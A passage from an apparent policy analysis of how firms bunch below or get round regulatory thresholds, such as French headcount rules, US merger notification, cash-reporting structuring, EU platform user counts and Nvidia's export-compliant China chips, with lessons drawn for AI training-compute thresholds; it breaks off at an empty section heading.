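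Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, because hidden workers would have contracts and pension rights and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. That is a good argument that firms don't hide workers from the state, but a firm can, without hiding anyone, write a lower total on a form that nobody checks.

They also found that firms just below 50 workers invest more per worker, work longer hours and are more productive, which looks like a real response to the cutoff. But some of the difference could come from firms underreporting their headcount. If a firm with 53 workers declares 49, its output and investment per declared worker rise by 8% without any change in the business. The longer hours could have the same cause if those firms report total hours correctly.

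The teams still disagree about the social security data. Garicano and colleagues also ran their model on it and got similar costs, because their estimate comes mostly from the drop in the number of firms above 50 employees, which they still saw, though less clearly. Askenazy and colleagues built their headcount from individual job records and saw no drop.

If the rebuilt headcounts are right, the French cost estimates lose much of their basis. They usually assume that a firm with 49 employees is giving up profitable growth, so the rules must cost it at least the profit it forgoes. But a firm that keeps growing and underreports its headcount gives up almost nothing, so the cluster at 49 shows only that the rules cost more than reporting a false number. Widespread non-compliance also means that many larger firms aren't paying the full cost that the models assign to them. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring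 Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, tries to save the method by treating part of the apparent distortion as evasion. Askenazy and colleagues doubt this will work, because some managers don't know they can cheat safely and others obey on principle.

The rules cost owners money. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for those that declare 50 or more. For a firm of 50, that gap comes to about €55,000. Askenazy and colleagues estimate that works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of it. Much of that money goes to the workers, so it isn't lost to the economy the way wasted effort would be.

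### Growth and innovation

A cutoff may also stop firms from trying to grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms holding a patent rises with firm size almost in a straight line until just below 50 employees, where it dips. Above 50 it rises again, but more slowly.

Firms near the threshold might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when demand grew for reasons outside their control. They identified which products each firm initially exported to which countries, then tracked how much of those products the same countries later imported from everywhere except France. If a firm sold cars to China in 2000, for example, later growth in China's car imports from other countries counted as a boost in demand for that firm. Firms generally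 patented more after such a boost, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues fit a growth model to these patterns and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and cut innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and cost the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. The missing patents are all for incremental improvements. Firms appear to pursue radical inventions as before, presumably because a big success would take them so far past 50 employees that the cost of crossing the threshold would hardly matter.

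This study also uses declared headcounts, but misreporting can't easily explain the dip. Firms that falsely declare 49 employees are bigger than they report, and bigger firms patent more, so they should raise the share of patent holders at 49 unless they patent unusually little for their size. I trust the dip more than the 5.7%, which depends heavily on how the slower rise above 50 is modeled. Only 4,084 of the firms patented anything in the whole period.

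The evidence on growth is less clear. Gourio and Roys find that, in the tax data, 34% of firms with 49 employees still have 49 a year later, while 17% of firms with 40 employees still have 40. When Askenazy and colleagues measured growth from social security records, firms that declared 49 employees grew about as much as those that declared 50 or more. They also found that actual size changes slightly less from year to year just below the threshold, which hints at a real response.

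If firms really do hold back their growth, the damage can build up, as Benzarti, Harju and Jysmä (2026) argued at an economics conference in April. Suppose a firm would have gone from 48 employees to 52 and then grown by 5% a year, but instead waits at 49 for two years before growing at the same rate. Unless it catches up, it will be about 15% smaller in every later year than it would have been. With many such firms, the whole size distribution shifts, and estimates based only on the cluster just below the cutoff understate the distortion.

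French firms that under-report their workforce seem either to catch up with similar firms or never to have fallen behind, since ten years later they are almost as likely to declare 50 or more employees. The compounding argument also applies less directly to AI models than to firms. A firm keeps most of its workforce from one year to the next, but a lab that kept its last model under a compute threshold can make the next one ten times bigger.

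### Share values and car weights

US securities law has thresholds based on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have generally had to pay an auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found companies bunching below several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, and used that bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

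A company can't set its own share price, but it has some influence over its float. Insiders can hold more of the shares, and the company decides which shareholders count as insiders when it reports the figure. The rules also use the float from only one day a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), a summary of the work, notes that such manipulation has made the rules' effects hard to measure. A study that compares companies just below a threshold with those just above it is partly comparing companies that chose to avoid the rules with companies that didn't.

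The 4% cost is inferred from companies' behaviour, so it has the same weakness as the French figures. If a company can get below the threshold by reclassifying a shareholder, a researcher who assumes it gave up real value will overestimate the cost of the rule.

Cars are a closer match to AI models, because the manufacturer chooses a car's weight when designing it. Japan set fuel-economy targets that became easier in steps as a car got heavier, so a few extra kilograms could move a car to a more lenient target. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that cars clustered just on the heavy side of each step, where the target was easier. When the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain except by the rule. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers added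 an average of 110 kg to about 10% of cars.

The added weight is real, since a car's weight is easy to check. It also worked against the purpose of the rule, because heavier cars burn more fuel and do more harm in a crash. Undertraining an AI model to stay below a threshold at least makes the model less capable.

Carmakers sell many models in a wide range of weights, and Japan's targets had many steps, so Ito and Sallee could look for bunching at far more points than anyone studying compute thresholds will be able to.

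### Where bunching is strong

Many size rules produce no visible cluster of firms below the cutoff. Garicano and colleagues cite studies from Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India in which firms grow more slowly just below a threshold, but the overall size distribution hardly changes. Poor data may partly explain this. In their own model, the French bulge becomes almost invisible if the typical error in measured size is about 50% instead of 15%. Outside estimates of training compute often have errors at least that large, so a graph of them could look smooth even if labs were bunching.

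Firms can cluster tightly just below a cutoff when they have precise control over the number being measured. A carmaker can choose a car's weight to within a few kilograms, and a French employer can report any headcount it likes. Actual staff numbers are harder to control, since people resign and orders come in unexpectedly. An AI lab is closer to the carmaker because it can plan a training run's compute in advance.

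How many firms cluster just below a cutoff depends on how much they save by staying under it compared with what it costs them to get there. The savings don't need to be large. In the model by Garicano and colleagues, the jump in costs at 50 employees is only about a fifth of one salary, and if many firms are just reporting 49 employees when they have more, almost any saving is enough. Clustering alone can't show whether a rule is burdensome or firms can adjust easily, so Miglino and Roma, in *The costs of firm growth*, separately estimate how easily Italian firms adjust their revenue, assets and employment.

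Weak checks on what firms report make it even easier to stay below a threshold, but if nobody enforces the duties above it, firms have no reason to. Aghion and colleagues think the French cluster just below 50 employees is so visible because France enforces its labour laws strictly, with many inspectors and strong unions. Askenazy and colleagues think it exists because nobody checks the headcount. They could both be partly right, since a firm believed to have 50 employees can't easily avoid a works council but can easily report 49. Compute thresholds could produce similar clustering if regulators enforce the duties strictly but accept each developer's own count of its FLOP.

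## How have regulators stopped firms from splitting or relabelling themselves?

A regulator that wants fewer firms just below a threshold can make the measured figure harder to manipulate, or reduce the benefit of staying under the threshold. Governments have tried both approaches in rules on headcounts, mergers, cash deposits and online platforms. They seem to have found it easier to stop crude splitting than to deal with firms that really do stay small or that find a label the rule doesn't cover.

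### France's five-year wait

With the PACTE law of 2019, France tried to soften the thresholds that had led many firms to declare 49 employees. Since January 2020, many of the duties that start at 50 employees apply only after a firm has had at least 50 for five calendar years in a row. One full calendar year below 50 ends the duties and restarts the count. *Loi Pacte quelles implications en droit du travail*, a guide by the law firm Soulier Avocats, calls this the law's main change to how thresholds work. The law also abolished or raised several smaller thresholds, and it based most duties on a headcount that the social security agencies calculate for the firm, though the works council rules kept their own counting method.

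The wait makes the 50th hire cheaper, since the owner no longer has to start sharing profits soon afterwards. But because the wait restarts when a firm falls below 50 employees, it also creates a new way to game the rule. A firm with 53, 55, 57 and 58 employees in four successive years can average 49 in the fifth and restart the wait. Few firms would lay off nine people for that, but one whose headcount moves between 49 and 51 could put the duties off indefinitely without intending to.

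Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) looked for effects of the law in data up to 2022 in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, written for France Stratégie, the government policy institute that ran the official evaluation. In tax returns, where firms state their own headcount, the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees has become less steep. For every 100 firms that declared 48 or 49 employees, 38 declared 50 or 51 in 2017, and 52 did in 2022. They suggest that managers may now worry less about crossing the threshold. But the ratio was already rising in 2018 and 2019, before the five-year rule applied. That fits another of their explanations better, which is that firms may have brought their tax returns into line with the official headcounts that the agencies began sending them in 2018.

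The social security records show no cluster of firms at 49 employees, before or after the law, but they do show more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a power law predicts. Mikayelyan and colleagues estimate the excess at about 4,100 firms in 2018 and 4,800 in 2022. This is weak evidence either way, because something other than the threshold could cause the excess. Still, a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not have completed its five years by 2022, so the delayed duties did not yet apply to such firms, and the excess persisted.

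Firms just below 50 employees became more likely to reach that threshold, but Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a strong job market. Of the firms with 46 to 49 employees in 2015, 39% had reached 50 three years later, compared with 47% of those that size in 2019. The share of firms with 66 to 69 employees that reached 70, where there is no threshold, rose about as much, from 46% to 55%.

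Researchers checked whether French firms split themselves up to stay below 50 employees. If they did, independent firms approaching that size should be unusually likely to belong to a group three years later. The share that do rises smoothly with size and has no jump near the threshold. One reason may be that French law lets a court or an agreement treat several linked companies as one "economic and social unit" and add up their staff. The unit must then share profits once it has 50 employees in total, however many companies it includes. Another reason may be that a firm that can simply declare 49 employees has little need to create a subsidiary.

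Firms near the threshold did not have unusually many machines, trainees or apprentices. Mikayelyan and colleagues had no suitable data on outsourcing, the most likely form of relabelling, but they cite earlier research that found that between 1984 and 2003 French manufacturers used subcontractors to avoid the thresholds.

Employees lose out during the five-year wait. A worker whose firm reached 50 staff in 2020 could have had to wait until 2025 for the right to a share of its profits. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, called for a government report on this effect.

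### Mergers that escape review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies of a merger above a certain value and wait, typically 10 to 30 days, before they complete it, so that the agencies can object before the businesses combine. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from an effective $10 million to $50 million. It now rises each year with national income, and reached $133.9 million in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

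The 2001 change is a useful experiment because it exempted a large group of deals at once without altering which mergers are legal. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still needed notification, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates that there were 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, which over a decade absorbed target firms with about $50 billion of revenue.

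Wollmann found that companies changed their behaviour throughout the exempt range, attempting mergers that they would previously have expected the agencies to block. A bunching estimate would miss this change. Wollmann didn't measure bunching, because deal prices cluster too heavily at round numbers. The records held 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 7 in a $100,000-wide band just below that price and 9 in one just above.

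Merging firms also became more secretive. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* examines deals whose price the parties never published, about 60% of the total. Before 2001, the number of these deals rose and fell with the number of other deals, but by 2011 it had grown by nearly 50% relative to them. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could draw the agencies' attention to a deal the clients didn't have to report. With the unpublished-price deals included, exempt mergers between competitors affected about $658 billion of output, more than twice the estimate based on published prices alone.

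Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the first study hadn't shown any harm, since more mergers between competitors need not mean less competition. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes later research by Wollmann that did find harm among dialysis clinics, where exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and lowered the quality of care. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

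John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found that an unusual number of deals between 2001 and 2019 were valued just below the notification threshold, and that the cluster moved with the threshold each year (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). There was no cluster in hotels and real estate, where deals never have to be notified, or around the following year's threshold. Buyers in the clustered deals tended to pay a lower premium and offer other benefits instead, such as a job for the acquired firm's chief executive or better insurance for its directors. Many of the deals included earnouts, later payments that depend on how the business performs, which give the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. The parties were more often direct competitors, and in retail the prices of their products jumped afterwards.

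One of the agencies' two defences against splitting is a set of rules for adding purchases together. According to a summary by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the notification system, a buyer must count the shares it already holds in a company along with those it is about to buy, and purchases of assets from one seller can count together under a 180-day rule. These rules have gaps. For example, if a buyer has already taken control of one of the seller's subsidiaries, that purchase doesn't count toward the next.

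The other defence is a general clause, Rule 801.90, under which the agencies disregard any device used to avoid notification and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The regulations in FTC (2010) give the example of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner signs five contracts with the same buyer, each for four stores at $12 million, to be completed on five successive days. Every contract is below the $50 million threshold, and the ordinary rules don't add the purchases together because control of each store passes before the next sale. Under Rule 801.90, they count as one sale of $60 million.

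Canon and Toshiba split a deal in a more elaborate way in 2016. Toshiba was in financial trouble and wanted to sell its medical equipment business before its accounts closed on 31 March, which left no time for a review. It sold Canon one non-voting share and a set of options for about $6 billion, and sold all the voting shares to a newly created company for $900. Neither sale needed notification on its own. Canon later notified the agencies and then used the options to take control. The agencies sued in 2019, and each company paid $2.5 million to settle, a combined total of less than 0.1% of the price.

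In a commentary on that case, the FTC says its test for avoidance is whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the notification. But a company that really does buy less than the threshold amount breaks no rule, even if it kept the purchase small to escape review. Wollmann had assumed that the Act forbids companies from adjusting a deal's value to escape review. On the FTC's reading, much of the cluster that Kepler and colleagues found could be legal, which would help explain why it has persisted despite Rule 801.90.

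Enforcement has been sporadic and has focused on clear violations, according to *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. In the late 1980s, for example, some investors had an investment bank buy shares for them to keep their own holdings below the threshold, which was then $15 million. Donald Trump paid $750,000 to settle one of those cases.

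Relabelling is harder to stop. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and core engineers. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset, and hiring people isn't an acquisition either, so the deal went ahead without notification even though it was worth more than 150 times the threshold. Two US senators suggested in March 2026 that this was unlawful avoidance. HSF Kramer thinks it wasn't, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others, and because no ownership changed hands later, as happened with Canon. If that is right, a clause against avoidance can't make up for a definition of acquisition that leaves out non-exclusive licences and hiring.

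The agencies can still challenge an unreported merger, though they may then have to separate businesses that have already combined. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest US technology companies to list ten years of acquisitions, and learned of more than 1,000 that they had never reported. The European Commission went further in 2021 and encouraged national authorities to refer mergers to it even if they fell below those authorities' own thresholds. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ended most of that practice in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, partly because companies need to know in advance whether a merger requires approval.

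### Cash deposits of $9,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Customers could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions to evade a report. This applies even if the money is legal. The 2003 text of the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

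Investigators can't observe a depositor's purpose, so they relied on the pattern of deposits. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the US tax authority's inspector general (TIGTA), examined a sample of 278 structuring investigations where the source of the money was clear. In 91% of them the money was legal, and it came mostly from businesses such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellers. Agents had usually seized the money because of the deposit pattern, before they asked the owner anything. In 54 cases the owner had a reasonable explanation for keeping deposits below $10,000, and in most of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had looked into it.

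A shop that takes $9,500 a day in cash produces the same deposit pattern as someone dodging the report. A cluster of deposits just below $10,000 can prove that some customers are splitting them, but not which ones. In October 2014 the tax authority changed its policy to pursue only illegal money, barring exceptional circumstances, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* explains that, under more recent guidance, a transaction near $10,000 isn't suspicious in itself, and a bank needs some reason to suspect evasion before reporting it.

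Honest customers and their banks also bear the cost of the paperwork. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the number of reports had grown by about 62% since 2002 and that investigators use only a small portion of them. It also recommended simpler rules for adding transactions together. The IRS, the tax authority, defends the current threshold by citing a 98% conviction rate in recent cases that used banks' reports, but that rate doesn't measure how many of those cases would have failed without the reports. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed for a higher threshold, and the Treasury was discussing one (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

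How much splitting the offence prevents is unknown, because a successful split leaves no report behind.

### Platforms that count their own users

Two EU laws on online platforms set thresholds by number of users. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, presumes that a large company is a "gatekeeper" if one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the past three financial years.

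Platforms count their own users under the EU's Digital Services Act, and who qualifies as a user is open to argument. The fashion retailer Zalando published a figure of about 83 million, then argued that only about 30 million should count because much of its site is an ordinary shop and the Act covers only the part where outside sellers offer goods. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen the outside sellers' listings, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep records that could prove a lower figure.

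Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version had enough users to meet the Digital Markets Act's thresholds. The European Commission decided that the three were a single service, so it didn't need the Act's ban on splitting up a service to get below the thresholds. That ban lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper anyway if it tries to do this.

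The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. It did so in April 2024 with iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, which had slightly too few end users but eleven times the required number of business users. The decision followed an investigation of nearly eight months, whereas a company above the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it can show otherwise. The EU's AI Act contains a comparable power. The Commission has designated only a few dozen services under either platform law, which is too few to test for bunching. The evidence that these tools work is therefore limited to individual disputes that the Commission has won.

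### The tools and their costs

| Tool | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up affiliates | One business posing as several | Firms must track what related companies do, and someone has to decide which ones are related |
| Adding up over time | A series of small deals or deposits | More record-keeping; firms can wait until the period ends |
| Averaging, or several years above the threshold | A dip on the day of measurement | Fast-growing firms stay outside the rule for longer |
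| Phased duties | A large saving from staying just below | More thresholds to police; some firms get lighter duties than before |
| A clause against circumvention | Structures with no purpose except avoidance | Uncertainty about what is allowed; innocent people may fit the pattern |
| Discretionary designation | Important cases that fall below the number | Less certainty for firms; slow decisions and lawsuits |
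| Penalties for misreporting | False counts | Regulators need a second source to check; honest mistakes become risky |

Averaging suits numbers that go up and down, such as staff, users or a company's share value, but the compute used to train a model can only go up, so there is nothing to average. A five-year wait suits AI even less, because developers will usually have replaced a model long before it ends.

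Unlike the other tools, phasing leaves the count alone and shrinks the notch. In the earlier worked example, where the lab's value of scale, *a*, was $50 million, a compliance cost of $20 million at the cutoff stopped every lab that wanted up to 1.88 times the cutoff's compute. If the regulator divides the same duties into four steps of $5 million each, at well-separated cutoffs, each step stops only the labs that want up to 1.37 times its cutoff. With 20 models in every tenfold range of compute, about 11 would stop short of a cutoff, compared with five or six before. Despite this extra bunching, the combined loss falls by half, from about $37 million to $18 million, because each gives up much less.

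Anti-circumvention rules differ mainly in how much a regulator has to prove about motive. The structuring law depends entirely on motive, which is how restaurant owners lost money they had earned legally. Rule 801.90 also depends on purpose, but it covers only deals that would need notification if the parties had done them openly, so a purchase too small to need notification is exempt whatever the buyer's motive. France counts the staff of companies in an economic and social unit together, even if the companies had good reasons to be separate. This rule is easier to apply, but it also imposes the extra duties on groups that never meant to avoid them.

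Penalties for misreporting require the least new law, since most regimes already forbid false statements. Both EU platform laws allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for supplying incorrect information. The difficulty is detecting false reports. France's social security records would have exposed the false headcounts if officials had compared them with the tax returns.

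## Has this already happened with AI chips?

AI chips, which train and run models, are the best-documented case in AI of products designed to stay below a regulatory threshold. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Until 2026 applicants could expect a refusal, so chips above the threshold were shut out of the Chinese market. Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, twice designed chips to stay below the threshold, and both times the government changed the rules in response.

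### October 2022: slower links

The first rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power that later rules call total processing performance (TPP):

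TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying the speed by the number of bits roughly cancels out that difference. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Its links to other A100s run at 600 GB/s, according to a datasheet from Nvidia (2020). That put it 4% above the TPP cutoff and exactly at the link-speed cutoff, so the government probably set both with this chip in mind.

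Nvidia responded with the A800, whose links run at 400 GB/s. Lenovo Press, which publishes Lenovo's server guides, describes that as the only difference from the A100. Nvidia also made a version of the newer and much faster H100 for China, the H800, with slower links and weaker 64-bit arithmetic. 64-bit arithmetic matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

Slow links hinder training because a large run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for data. Software can make up for some of the lost time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised how it divided the work among them to compensate for the slower links.

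This rule was weak because it applied only to chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could exempt a chip by leaving its processing power unchanged and reducing the other feature, which customers would miss less.

### October 2023: processing power and density

A year later the government dropped the test of link speed. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an engineering reference page, dates the new lines to October 2023. The rule now covers a data-centre chip if it meets any one of these conditions:

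- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more

Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a limit on it, a manufacturer could replace one powerful chip with several small ones, each below the TPP threshold, and let the customer connect them. Adding up affiliates prevents roughly the same workaround by firms, which could otherwise split into smaller companies that each fall below a threshold.

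The A800 and H800 had kept their full processing power, so both were now above the line. Within weeks, on 9 November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements. The most powerful, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the line of 2,400.

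The H20 is a large chip with many of its cores switched off. A software test found 78 working core clusters, out of 144 in the full design. Switching off cores lowers the density as well as the TPP, because the chip's area stays the same. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives the density as 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with the H20's TPP would enter the rule's lighter tier. Press reports tended to compare the density with 5.92, the limit between the lighter tier and the stricter one.

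The rule also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of 5,286. Gaming cards are exempt from the density tests, so Nvidia only had to get the TPP below 4,800. It made the RTX 4090D, with 14,592 cores instead of 16,384. 3DTested lists the same top clock speed for both cards, which implies a TPP of about 4,708 for the new one. Nvidia also blocked overclocking, so owners couldn't raise the card's TPP back above the threshold. TweakTown's *The GeForce RTX 4090 D for China is 5% slower* reports the small loss in performance, and the price in China was the same.

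| Rule | Cutoff | Chip | Its value | Margin below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Links of 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| | | H800 | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| October 2023 | TPP of 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| | Density of 3.2 | H20 | 2.9 | 9% |
| | TPP of 4,800 (gaming cards) | RTX 4090D | about 4,708 | 1.9% |
| April 2025 | The H20's own memory bandwidth or link speed | H20 | 4,000 GB/s; 900 GB/s | None |
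| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 | H200 | 15,832 | 25% |
| | | AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 1% |
| | Memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 26% |
| | | AMD MI325X | 6,000 GB/s | 8% |

Nvidia slowed its chips' links when the rule limited link speed, then cut processing power when the rule changed to target that. The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed. Japanese carmakers also adapted their products to the new limits when their government moved the weight steps in its fuel-economy rules.

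### What the score left out

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power. Some reports say about three-quarters, but the two chips' specifications don't support that. The H20 has more memory than the H100, with 96 GB compared with 80 GB, and reads it faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) compared with 3.35 TB/s in the H100 datasheet hosted by Cisco.

Memory bandwidth matters because a language model has to read its parameters from memory each time it produces a token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user almost a fifth faster, using less than 3% of its processing power. Patel and colleagues similarly put the H20 at more than 20% faster than the H100 for running language models.

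The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. On these figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 and reaches its own limit at nearly 300. This simple calculation ignores the memory needed to keep track of each user's conversation, and accounting for it would extend the H20's lead.

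Training is usually limited by processing power, whereas running models is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from IFP, a Washington think tank. A developer would need six or seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100, which makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The Chinese company Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the export rules. The two uses also now overlap more, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers during training, and fast memory helps with that.

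So the 2023 rule limited what it measured, but it did much less to limit China's ability to run models. That ability became more valuable as more people used models and as developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. This time the government had set the cutoff at the H20's own specifications, using measures that the TPP score ignores.

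The restriction led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. That summer, the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). But IFP notes that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20, apparently to encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

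President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, then issued the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers still need a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

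These cutoffs are again close to existing products. The MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD was already selling it, and the rule lists it as an example of a qualifying chip, so in this case the government fitted the cutoff to the chip. Because the chip came first, its position just below the cutoff isn't evidence of gaming.

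The 2026 rule also makes it harder to design a new chip to fall just below its thresholds. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the government published it. Applicants have to explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. A seller can't send China more than half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. Because the government only considers applications for chips below both thresholds, without guaranteeing approval, a manufacturer has less to gain from designing a chip to meet them.

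Measured by TPP alone, the rules are almost back where they started. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing power of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. Once the H200 became exportable, the gap fell to 3.54 times, the same as under the original 2022 rule. The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which the government banned in 2023 for being too powerful, and it has much better memory.

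Despite the permission, Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China when it forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

### Circumvention or compliance?

Officials thought Nvidia was defeating the purpose of the rules. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence conference in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reported that she also wanted the government to give chipmakers a goal to respect as well as a cut line.

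In practice, new controls took much longer than a day. The A800 and H800 stayed legal to export to China until the rule changed a year later, and the H20 until about 18 months after the rule it was designed to comply with. Raimondo complained in the same speech that her export control office had a budget of only $200 million.

The industry argues that a published threshold is meant to tell companies what they may sell. On this view, a company that sells a chip with a TPP of 2,368 when the limit is 2,400 has complied with the law, and the government could have limited memory bandwidth too if it wanted to. Companies also need to know the rules before they spend billions on production, and Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is an example of what can happen when they don't. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, warned that overly broad controls would push foreign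 customers towards other suppliers, Fierce Electronics reported.

Which side is right depends on the chip. The A800 fits Yew and colleagues' three tests for avoision quite well. It kept the A100's full processing power and escaped on a technicality, because the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions. The H20 is a harder case because Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's processing power. That is a big concession if the controls were meant to slow the training of large models in China. But if they were meant to keep China from having good AI chips at all, as Raimondo's remarks suggest, the H20 undermined that purpose.

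Outside analysts disagree about how well the 2023 thresholds worked. *Whack-a-Chip* calls the approach of chasing chips with performance thresholds deeply flawed, partly because more efficient training software gets more out of the chips that remain legal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building safeguards into chips, argues that the 2023 update covered the relevant chips well enough that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. Smuggling suggests that buyers found the legal chips a poor substitute, but the government's decision to restrict the H20 in 2025 shows that it no longer thought the 2023 thresholds were enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that chip controls don't stop users in China from renting the same chips in data centres abroad.

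### What carries over to training compute

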